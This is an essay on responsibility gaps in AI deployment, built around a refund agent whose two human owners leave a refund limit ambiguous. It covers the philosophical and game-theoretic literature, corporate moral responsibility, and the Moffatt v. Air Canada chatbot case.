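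The last of the four is a gap in active responsibility, which is forward-looking. It exists when people who build or use AI don't realise that preventing a harm is their duty, or realise it but lack the ability or motivation to do it. Naming owners directly addresses the lack of awareness, provided that someone tells them. In Microsoft's scheme, a manager who inherits the sponsorship of an agent without being told is unaware of the duty, and a sponsor who can't change an agent's security settings lacks the ability. The refund agent's owners had a different problem, because nobody had given either of them the duty to prevent the harm.

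Naming owners also risks making them scapegoats. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following John Danaher, note that gaps in culpability may feed a desire for a scapegoat. A register of owners makes one easy to find, even if the person listed met none of the conditions for blame.

Owners might try to avoid a responsibility gap by openly accepting responsibility. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by performing a speech act, which roughly means making something so by declaring it, as in a promise. Writing about opaque medical AI, Nyholm and Lang want those involved to volunteer for some moral responsibility even where they are not strictly blameworthy. This is sensible for explaining and repairing harm, because an owner can promise to deal with whatever the agent does and can fairly be held to that promise.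 But promising can't make an owner guilty of a mistake. And if two owners each accept responsibility only for their own half of the work, neither promise covers a mismatch between the halves.

### Do responsibility gaps exist, and do they matter?

Some philosophers think the worry is overblown. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist but argues that they can't plausibly arise when someone has been careless or malicious. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do. Anyone who believes in gaps therefore has to describe a case in which people handle a machine with due care and its autonomy makes them blameless. Königs thinks nobody has specified such cases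 well enough.

The kettle refunds are a weak candidate for a responsibility gap. Careful owners who know that an agent is unpredictable will cap what it can give away, so if these owners set no cap, they were arguably careless. If they did set one, the company lost only $200, and a gap over so small a loss matters little. An agent that can do serious harm in a single step would be a better candidate, though deploying it at all might have been careless.

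Königs also doubts that gaps would do much damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that people who take less care don't escape blame, so they still have an incentive to be careful.

The $72,000 is harder for him to deal with. It does not count as a responsibility gap on his definition, which requires that nobody is responsible because the machine is autonomous. He sets aside the problem of many hands by putting one engineer in sole charge of his imaginary vehicle, although he expects some of his findings to carry over to cases with several people. The point about carelessness carries over only partly, because whether someone was careless depends on how much care the job required, and the two owners disagree about that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a similar objection to two other sceptics, Thomas Simpson and Vincent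 Müller, who compare accidents with AI to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took all reasonable precautions. They object that people are still trying to work out what counts as reasonable precautions for AI.

The reassurance about incentives has the same problem. Two people who know they will be blamed for carelessness may each do their own task very carefully and never check how the tasks fit together. Königs could reply that the resulting loss is a blameless accident, which a company can tolerate. But tolerating accidents makes more sense when preventing them is expensive or impossible, and here one question would have prevented the loss.

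*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) explores how people can and can't hold machines themselves responsible. In another 2021 article, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new kinds of entity. This view partly fits the kettle case, where the owners might rewrite the agent's instructions and watch it more closely for a while, much as they would with an employee who had made a strange mistake. But correcting the agent would not settle which owner should have spoken up about the limit.

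### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, take the most radical view, which is that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are blameless. For the rest, the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In their 2024 article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the concept is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Their argument runs as follows:

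1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, and a gap as defined can't exist.

The argument has force against that definition, but much less against the looser idea that a gap is a case in which someone *seems* responsible and nobody turns out to be. A director of the retailer could feel sure that somebody must answer for the $72,000, investigate, and find that neither owner meets the conditions. She would be surprised, but she would not have contradicted herself. The argument is also compatible with van de Poel's version, in which the blame belongs to the collective. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves accept that an organisation can be blameworthy if it is a moral agent.

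They explain the director's surprise by saying that people who see a harm tend to assume that blame must be fitting, and forget to look for indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is to blame for having got into it. The indirect blame can also belong to someone else. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish an organisation's "operators", who contribute directly to what it does, from its "enablers", who set things up for them. They describe an industrial plant where the safety officers and facility managers fail to put in crucial safety measures, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The safety officers and managers are to blame, and the operators have an excuse because the measures weren't their job.

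This suggests looking above the two owners, to the executive who created their jobs. If that executive split ownership of the refund agent without saying who would check the settings against the policy, and should have known better, then the executive is to blame for the $72,000 loss. This is the sceptics' best reply, and it may well be correct in many real companies. But it fails if the executive followed a template that most of the industry considers good practice and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then call the loss an accident.

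They also warn against an "anthropomorphic mistake". A shop assistant who handed the same customer $80 three times would be in trouble, so people may assume that someone must be equally to blame when software does it. But current machines can't respond to moral reasons, which makes them more like young children than shop assistants, and no one assumes that every mess a child makes has a culprit. The warning is fair, but people might still feel that someone should answer for the $72,000 because two competent adults could have prevented the loss by talking to each other.

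Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap when it has less control than the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. The test is whether it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The refund agent gives away its own company's money, so the idea fits better with an agent that collects payments, where the same faults would take $80 from each customer three times. A control gap can be latent, existing before it causes any harm, as the mismatch over the limit did from the first day. This is a practical advantage because a company can look for control gaps before anything has happened, instead of only looking for culprits afterwards.

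Those who create and maintain an artificial agent have a duty to close its control gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer four ways to do so. The first is to turn the agent into a moral agent, which is unrealistic for refund software. The second is meaningful human control, which requires people who understand the system well enough to step in and correct it, such as a reviewer who can see each customer's running total. The third is safety engineering, which could add barriers such as a per-customer limit or an alert when refunds suddenly triple. The fourth is social control, which restricts where and how the agent operates, perhaps by confining it to small orders.

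The duty to close a control gap falls on the agent's enablers, and both owners of the refund agent are enablers, since one decided its rules and the other built its connections. Either could say that closing the gap was the other's job, so this duty can go unassigned in the same way as the duty to check the limit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks come close to this point when they discuss organisations. They observe that members' roles have to fit together, because otherwise information that one person passes on may never arrive where it is needed, and they treat a better fit between roles as a way of closing a control gap. For the refund agent, it would be enough to give one particular person the job of asking "$200 per what?" before the agent went live.

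## Can two decision-makers be arranged so that someone is always responsible?

Giving one person the job of asking about the $200 would fix one mismatch. A more general fix would be an arrangement in which someone is responsible whatever goes wrong. Logicians and economists have studied whether such arrangements exist. They list each party's choices, the order in which the parties choose, and the result of each combination of choices, then ask who could have prevented each result.

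Most of this work relies on a test of counterfactual responsibility. A party is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The test adapts the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and rejected in 1969. Under this test, a responsibility gap occurs when no party is responsible for an outcome, and diffusion occurs when more than one party is.

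Passing the test does not make someone blameworthy. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light just before a lorry ran into the back of his car. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, even if its driver braked. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, so he is counterfactually responsible for it and the lorry driver is not. But the uncle was trying to obey the law, and the driver may have been following too closely, a choice made before the story starts. The test covers control but not knowledge or wrongdoing. It is still useful for judging a dual-owner scheme, because giving someone a duty to prevent a harm achieves little if they have no way to prevent it.

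### Three games for two owners

Suppose a company can prevent excessive refunds in two ways. The purpose owner can have staff review large refunds, and the integration owner can set a hard limit in the software. Either safeguard is enough. An owner who puts their safeguard in place is careful, and one who doesn't is lax.

| | Integration owner careful | Integration owner lax |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose owner careful | No harm | No harm |
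| Purpose owner lax | No harm | Harm: both responsible |

An excessive refund goes out only if both owners are lax. Either could have stopped it, so both are responsible. Responsibility is diffused, but there is no gap. Jiang and Naumov use an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which two factories can dump waste in a river and the fish die only if both do. Each factory can blame the other, and Jiang and Naumov count this "circle of blame" as a defect. It is milder than a gap, since an investigator has two people to hold responsible instead of none. Making the parties choose in turn doesn't remove the circle, because each could still have prevented the harm.

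In a second game, each owner keeps a copy of the agent's password for the payment system, and a thief needs only one copy. Neither owner knows how careful the other is being.

| | Integration owner careful | Integration owner lax |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose owner careful | No harm | Harm: nobody responsible |
| Purpose owner lax | Harm: nobody responsible | Harm: nobody responsible |

If both owners leave their copies unguarded, neither could have prevented the theft alone, so there is a gap. Under the test, there is also a gap when only the integration owner is lax, although most people would hold that owner responsible. The test counts a party as responsible only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the theft whatever the other party did, and guarding one copy would not have helped if the purpose owner had been lax too.

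Taking turns removes part of this gap. If the integration owner can see that the other copy is safe, being careful is certain to prevent a theft, so an integration owner who is lax is responsible. But if the purpose owner goes first and is lax, nobody is responsible. Clemency petitions can leave the same gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row needs the support of both a board and the governor. Jiang and Naumov imagine a case in which the board refuses and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The governor could not have overruled the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused.

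In the third game, about the refund limit, the harm is a mismatch between what the purpose owner means and what the integration owner builds.

| | Integration owner builds "$200 per customer" | Integration owner builds "$200 per payment" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose owner means "$200 per customer" | Match | Mismatch: nobody responsible |
| Purpose owner means "$200 per payment" | Mismatch: nobody responsible | Match |

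If the two owners choose without seeing each other's choice, neither can guarantee a match, so neither is responsible for a mismatch. Taking turns closes this responsibility gap. An integration owner who can see the purpose owner's choice can always match it, and is therefore responsible for any mismatch. The purpose owner is not responsible, because no choice they make can force the integration owner to match it. The order could also be reversed, with the purpose owner reading the finished configuration and adjusting the policy to fit. The company can therefore decide in advance who will be responsible for a mismatch by deciding who chooses last.

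A third decision-maker complicates this. Jiang and Naumov describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour, and each dancer has costumes in three colours. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. If she chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible if neither does. A company that adds a risk team to its two owners would have to reconsider the order in which they decide.

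With two owners and a handful of choices, a company can check for gaps by filling in a table, but this becomes very hard with many parties. The check has to establish that, for every harmful combination of choices, some party had a choice that would have prevented the harm whatever the others chose afterwards. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for a complexity class called Π₃, so no efficient method for solving it is known.

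### Does one owner have to be in charge?

In the refund-limit game, taking turns works because the last chooser controls whether there is a match. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that two parties can avoid diffusion only if one of them has similar control, as a "dictator" who from the start can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the other does. The result applies when the parties take turns, everyone sees all the earlier moves and nothing depends on chance.

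Diffusion can arise when there is no dictator. Suppose one owner can reject a proposal or pass it to the other, who then approves or rejects it. If both let a bad proposal through, each could have stopped it. In their full proof, Naumov and Tao first show that in any arrangement without diffusion, one party must gain complete control at some point, whatever the parties do. They then treat the process as a race to gain that control first. In a finite race between two players, with no luck, hidden moves or ties, one player can always force a win, so that player has complete control from the beginning.

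The paper's abstract describes the dictator as "making the decision unilaterally", which is a little stronger than what the proof shows. In the refund-limit game with turns, the last chooser counts as a dictator even though the other owner also makes a choice. Diffusion can also occur when there is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's model of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or pass it over a veto. (The model treats Congress as one party and leaves out the larger majority needed for an override.) If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

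The theorem also covers responsibility for good outcomes. Suppose the company distinguishes three results of the refund-limit game: a working limit per customer, a working limit per payment, and a mismatch. The integration owner, who chooses last, is no longer a dictator, because they can't produce a working limit per customer if the purpose owner has asked for one per payment. The theorem therefore implies that there must be diffusion somewhere. Either owner could have prevented a working limit per customer, so both are responsible for it, but this is shared credit for a good outcome. The integration owner is still the only one responsible for a mismatch, so the company can know whom to hold responsible for harm without putting one owner in charge of everything.

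Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove a companion result that allows simultaneous moves. When a decision has two possible outcomes and everyone knows all earlier steps, there is no gap if and only if every possible course of events reaches a point where one party can bring about either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship", and different parties may become the dictator in different circumstances. The equivalence fails once there is a third possible outcome.

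The answer again depends on which outcome is harmful. To launch a Minuteman II missile, the President must give the order and two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missile launches, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If it doesn't, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch. This suits people who mainly fear a launch. An agent that needs both owners' approval before it pays anyone has the same structure. Both owners are responsible if it makes a wrongful payment, but perhaps nobody is responsible if it never pays a customer who was owed money.

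Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reach a related conclusion with a looser test of responsibility. They hold people responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, contributed to the outcome, and could have chosen something less likely to contribute. They call a gap a "void", and use "fragmentation" for cases where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is split three ways between Alice and Ben, who are voting theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician, until the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a voting theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a voting theorist.

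Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation has a dictator. They reject dictators because concentrated power has drawbacks. They also reject voids, which could let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, so fragmentation is the remaining option. The theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation occurs in some course of events, possibly an unlikely one, and it treats every feature of an outcome as relevant, however trivial.

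Dual-owner schemes deliberately fragment responsibility. Braham and van Hees warn that this makes blame harder to compare, and the refund agent's owners could argue for a long time about whether an ambiguous instruction is worse than a wrong setting. The more serious problem, which also affects the refund limit, is that fragmentation does not rule out voids, outcomes for which no one is responsible. In a similar case from the paper, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. Each is responsible for where they went, but if the two places were equally likely, neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

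### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

In the password game with turns, a purpose owner who goes first and is lax leaves nobody responsible for the theft. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, point out that the purpose owner could have avoided this by being careful, since there would then have been either no theft or a theft for which the integration owner was responsible. This makes the purpose owner "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned nobody, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for it. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, nobody is responsible for the gap either, which makes it a second-order gap as well.

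Jiang and Naumov prove that higher orders eventually run out of gaps. If *n* parties each choose once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, then someone is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. For two owners the argument is short, provided that some combination of choices avoids the harm:

1. If the second owner could still have prevented the harm, the second owner is responsible for it.
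2. If not, the first owner's choice had already ruled out every safe result.
3. But the first owner could have made a choice that left a safe result available, and then the second owner would have been responsible for any harm.
4. So the first owner is second-order responsible.

This is the most encouraging formal result for dual-owner schemes, because there is always someone responsible without anyone being a dictator. But that person may be responsible only for the lack of a culprit, and it is not obvious that they should answer for the stolen money as a culprit would.

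The result also depends on the second owner seeing the first owner's choice. If the owners of the refund agent each choose without seeing the other's choice, neither can ensure that somebody will be responsible for a mismatch, so the gap remains at the second order too. Whoever set up the scheme might have been able to ensure this by requiring one owner to see the other's choice. By the same reasoning, an executive who had that option and did not use it is second-order responsible for the mismatch. This makes the idea that blame may lie with the person who split the ownership more precise.

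### The accountability horizon

So far, the problems come from how people divide decisions and would arise with any software. *The Accountability Horizon* presents an impossibility theorem that depends on how autonomous the AI is. It considers groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. Four axioms govern the shares:

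- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor reviews an AI system's recommendations, and the doctor's updates feed back into the system's next diagnosis. The paper scores each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how much of its behaviour its supervisor would not approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop.

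Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so by the first axiom only its members can have shares in them. The paper argues that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with *n* members, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). They have to reach 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

The accountability horizon is this threshold for the smallest such loop in the system. For a loop of three, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each share can be at most 0.3 and the three shares can total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

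The arithmetic is right, but the axioms conflict even without any AI. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof, knowing it has a one-in-six chance of hitting someone, and it does. Foreseeability limits his share of the responsibility to 1/6, but completeness requires it to be 1 because only he affected the outcome. Five-sixths of the responsibility is therefore unassigned, even though there is no feedback loop. The mistake is in the foreseeability axiom. A low probability can make a risk more reasonable to take, but if the risk was unreasonable, the person who took it is normally responsible for the whole result.

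The example also casts doubt on the paper's second claim, that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the horizon. The proof assumes that the probabilities different members could foresee add up to at least 1, and the brick thrower's is only 1/6. The paper also reports tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but these check whether the model is internally consistent, as the paper acknowledges, and not whether it describes real deployments.

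Even if its axioms are accepted, the theorem would have little bearing on dual-owner schemes. AI agents can hold shares of responsibility, so a complete division might assign most of it to software. The theorem also exempts systems without such a loop, however autonomous they are. The refund agent, running over a weekend with nobody watching it, has no such loop and still produces a gap. According to the paper, the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

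### What survives a better definition of responsibility?

Counterfactual responsibility faces the obvious objection that it demands a guarantee. People can rarely guarantee anything, but they can often make a harm less likely, and responsibility seems to come in degrees. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argued that philosophers had been too quick to conclude that individuals are not responsible when they act together. Their looser test gives a sensible answer in the password game. Any lax owner could have been careful and would then have contributed nothing to the theft, so every lax owner is responsible and no careful owner is. This removes the gap whether or not the owners take turns.

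The same test does not close the gap over the refund limit when neither owner knows what the other has chosen. Building a limit per customer is no safer than building one per payment if the other owner is equally likely to mean either. An owner who ignored good evidence of what the other meant would be responsible. But if both owners chose the option they had most reason to think would match, and their choices still differed, neither could have been expected to do better.

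Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, help explain the difference. They study panels whose members vote on several criteria, and the rules that combine those votes into a decision. A member is responsible for a decision if a different vote would have been at least as good at avoiding it as the one they cast, however the others voted, and better in some cases. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that there can be no gap if each criterion always counts in the same direction, as when a good reference can only help a job applicant.

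A gap can arise when the effect of one answer depends on another. In one of their examples, three experts advise on a farming policy. The government should adopt it only if it creates no inequality among farmers and if the answers to two further questions agree: whether the policy will produce a food surplus, and whether society needs one. All three experts say the policy will create no inequality and will produce a surplus, but that society doesn't need one, so the panel rejects it. If the rejection is a mistake, no expert is responsible, because no other vote would have been a surer way to avoid it. The theorem covers panels of at least three people, so it does not apply directly to two owners, but the refund limit has the same feature, since whether "per payment" is the right setting depends on what the other owner meant. Looser definitions therefore work well for duties to be careful,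 where more care never hurts, but they don't help with choices that are right or wrong only in combination.

A second objection concerns ignorance. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to pick without knowing which is which. If he loses, he passes the counterfactual test because the other straw would have won, but it would be silly to hold him responsible. In their work on gaps, Naumov and Tao therefore also require that a party know which strategy would have worked.

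This requirement weakens the remedy of taking turns. In the original refund story, the platform team chose second, but all it had seen was "$200". Like Bob, it had one right setting and no way to tell which, so the gap remained. For turns to work, the last chooser has to understand the earlier choice as well as receive it. A right to refuse to launch the agent would also close the gap, because the platform team would then know a sure way to prevent a mismatch. But refusing to launch an agent prevents every harm it could do, so by this test the team would be responsible for all of them, much as the uncle was responsible for the collision. The right to refuse makes blame fair only if it comes with a duty to use it in certain cases, such as when the team receives a limit without being told what it applies to.

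A third objection is that the two owners could have prevented the mismatch together, by agreeing on what the limit meant. Some theorists therefore assign responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov compare this approach with their own, using three factories that each have enough waste to kill the fish. The first decides not to dump, and then the second and third both do. The smallest group that could have saved the fish is the second and third together, which puts them back in a circle of blame. Second-order responsibility falls on the second factory alone, because if it had not dumped, the third would have been responsible for any deaths.

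When the refund agent's two owners each choose without knowing the other's choice, neither has second-order responsibility alone, and the smallest responsible group is the pair. Holding the pair responsible formally removes the gap, but each owner can still truthfully say that no setting or policy they could have chosen alone was sure to prevent the mismatch.

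## Can the company answer for what neither owner answers for?

The company divided the work between the two owners, and it could have told either of them to find out what the $200 applied to before the agent went live. If a company can be to blame in its own right, it might answer for the $72,000 even though neither owner does. People speak of companies this way when they blame an oil company for a spill, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether such talk is literally true.

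### How a company can hold a view of its own

Peter French made the best-known early case for corporate responsibility in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which sets out who may decide what and includes rules for telling when a decision counts as the corporation's own. One of his examples is Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. The executives who voted to join may each have had private reasons. But if the vote followed the company's procedures and fitted its established policy, then on French's account Gulf Oil joined for its own reasons and can be responsible for doing so.

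Critics such as John Danley replied that real decisions often bypass the official structure. The refund limit may be an example, if an engineer on the platform team picked "per transaction" from a menu and nobody at the retailer thought of that as setting company policy. French's account therefore fits the launch of the agent, which the company did decide on, better than it fits the mismatch.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) starts instead from how groups vote. Suppose the retailer has a three-person launch committee, and its policy is to launch an agent if and only if three safeguards are in place. The members vote as follows.

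| | Does the limit cap losses? | Will the software block duplicate payments? | Will someone notice a fault at the weekend? | Should the agent launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Head of the platform team | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of risk | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member thinks a different safeguard is missing, so all three oppose the launch. But two of the three members think each safeguard is in place, and under the policy an agent with all three safeguards should launch. This is a discursive dilemma, in which the majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent.

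The committee can avoid this problem by voting only on the launch. It then rejects the launch, even though a majority vote on each safeguard separately would find it in place. Alternatively, it can vote on the safeguards and apply the policy to the results, but then it launches an agent that all three members think is unsafe.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When questions are linked like these, no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members alike and all questions alike, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. They conclude that to act coherently, a group must sometimes hold a view that most or even all of its members reject. This makes it a group agent, an organisation whose decision procedures let it form and act on judgements of its own without needing a mind separate from its members.

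### What goes missing if companies can't be to blame?

A group might have views without being a fitting target of blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must face a choice between better and worse options, it must be able to judge which is which, and it must be able to act on that judgement. He thinks a company can meet all three, since it can put moral questions on its agenda and act on the answers.

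Pettit then argues that refusing to hold companies responsible leaves a deficit of responsibility. Employees can together cause a harm for which none of them is sufficiently to blame, and if the company isn't to blame either, nobody answers for it. People would also have an incentive to organise themselves in ways that produce such cases. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but a prosecution for manslaughter failed.

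The launch committee is a weaker example of a deficit than it first appears, because any member could have stopped the launch by changing one "yes" to "no". By Duijf and Van De Putte's test, all three are responsible for the launch, because voting "no" throughout was a surer way to prevent it. Pettit could reply that it is odd to blame people for answering honestly, but any of them could also have spoken up when the chair read out the result. The vote shows that a company can hold a view none of its members holds, without showing that the members are blameless.

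The two owners of the refund agent have a better excuse, since neither knew that there was a mismatch. The company may still have known, because all the facts were held somewhere within it. An American appeal court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in one visit by presenting several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not report it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. Other American courts have been more reluctant to find a company guilty by adding together what innocent employees knew.

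The owners' excuse is that the division of work kept them from seeing the whole problem. It is harder for the company to use this excuse, because it divided the work. This is a reason to add up the owners' knowledge and treat it as the company's, though that may seem unfair when nobody had put the facts together. The company can also do things that a single executive can't, such as testing every payment limit before launch and keeping a record of what went wrong with earlier limits. So it may be to blame even if the executive who split the ownership sensibly followed an industry template. But if no reasonable company would have caught the mismatch, the company has an excuse too, and corporate responsibility doesn't close the gap.

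### The case for blaming only people

Manuel Velasquez argued the opposite in a 1983 article, *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*. In his view, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they both form the intention and carry it out through bodily movements they directly control. Even if the intention is the company's, its employees carry out the act, and they can refuse. Velasquez also worried that blaming the company would shield the people who did wrong.

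Pettit answers by comparing a company to water that boils in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling also explains the crack, because it made it almost certain that some molecule would break it. Similarly, a company can arrange matters so that one employee or another will carry out its decision. The employee controls the act and may be to blame, but the company may be to blame too. The refund agent fits this analogy fairly well, since the outcome might have been the same if another competent engineer had configured the limit.

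Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, argues that moral claims about a group must translate into requirements for individual people. If a crime were irreducibly collective, he says, nobody could justly distribute blame or punishment among the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out several replies. French pointed out that some statements, such as "it disbanded", can be true only of a group. David Cooper observed that a club can survive a complete change of members, so a claim about the club need not imply anything about particular people. These replies show that some claims about groups don't reduce to claims about individuals, but a statement like "it disbanded" assigns no blame, so they don't establish that blame works the same way.

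Deborah Tollefsen comes closer, according to the Encyclopedia, by pointing to the resentment and indignation that people feel towards organisations. She denies that these emotions are mistaken or are really about individual members. But Carmela Parisani Axeman's thesis on French's theory raises the simpler possibility that people pass moral judgment on corporations to get them to accept causal or legal responsibility. If so, a passenger who is furious with an airline might calm down once it pays compensation.

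*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants Pettit that corporations can bear moral responsibility but argues that people still shouldn't attribute it to them, because doing so is incompatible with the values of a liberal society and achieves nothing useful that people couldn't achieve otherwise. The second reason is plausible for compensation, which doesn't require a theory of group agents. It is less convincing for prevention, because a company that sees duplicate payments as a cost of doing business may keep making them, whereas one that accepts that it did wrong has a further reason to stop.

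For the refund agent, the disagreement is mostly about whom to blame. Narveson would translate "the retailer should have checked the limit" into a statement about somebody, probably the executive who divided the work. If that executive has a good excuse, an individualist has to conclude that nobody was to blame, while Pettit can still blame the retailer. But a company can check a limit only by giving the job to a person or to software that a person looks after, so both sides should want the retailer to do that before the next weekend.

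### Are the two owners a responsible unit?

Perhaps the responsible group is just the two owners, not the whole company. But as the story stands, they are not a group agent. French distinguished organisations from mere aggregates, such as crowds, partly by their internal decision procedures. The two owners are named on the same line of a register, but they have no meeting, vote or other procedure for reaching a view together.

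Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised collection of people can be morally responsible. If several train passengers see one stranger attacking another and could easily restrain the attacker together, they are responsible if they fail to act. Held also describes a case where the right action is less obvious. Three passers-by find a man trapped and bleeding in a collapsed building. They could free him by working together, but they disagree about the method, and he dies. Held says they may not be responsible for failing to use any particular method, but they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves into a group that could choose one.

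This duty to organise depends on people being able to see that something needs doing, as the passers-by can see the trapped man. The refund agent's owners had no comparable warning on Friday afternoon, so Held's argument gives little reason to blame them for the mismatch. But suppose both received an alert on Saturday that refunds had tripled. Customer service could tell which refunds were genuine but couldn't read the payment logs, while the platform team could read the logs but couldn't tell which refunds were genuine. If each then waited for the other to call, Held's argument would apply, and they would share responsibility for the payments made after the alert.

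Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment requires a stronger relationship between people. In her example, two people go for a walk together. Each has openly shown they are ready to walk with the other, and this commits them as a pair. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Two people who happen to be walking side by side have no such claim on each other.

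The refund agent's owners look more like the people who happen to be side by side. Customer service sent over a refund limit, and the platform team built it into the agent. They could have changed this at a launch meeting by openly agreeing to keep refunds within what the company intended. Each could then have demanded, as a right, that the other explain the limit. But Gilbert also holds that a group can be blameworthy when no particular member is personally to blame. A joint commitment could therefore make the pair answerable and still leave an investigator unable to fault either person.

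Michael Bratman's account of shared intention identifies more exactly what was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, people who intend to do something together also intend to do it through individual plans that "mesh". The plans needn't fit yet, as when two people agree to paint a house but haven't yet chosen a colour. "$200 per customer" and "$200 per transaction" did not mesh, and neither owner had any intention about whether they should. However, Bratman's theory does not make the two owners together a moral agent that can bear blame.

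Anne Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) is more promising because it doesn't require an organised group or a prior agreement. She argues that people can hold a duty jointly when they can bring about a morally important result together, and each has good reason to ask what "we" should do and to work out their own part from the answer. The two owners could together have made the limit as built match the limit as written, and they worked for the same company on the same agent. If they knew that a limit written by one department and built by another often goes wrong, each had reason to treat it as a shared problem. Each owner's part would then have been simply to ask the other what the limit applied to.

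This would close the gap by making both owners partly to blame. It works only if they had some reason to suspect a problem, so a new owner with no experience of payment limits might still have an excuse. A company can easily remove most of that excuse by warning both owners that such mismatches happen.

### Why outsiders can usually go to the company

If the agent collected payments instead of refunding them, the same faults would overcharge customers by $144,000. Those customers would want the money back from the retailer, whichever department had misunderstood the limit.

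The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its AI told a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

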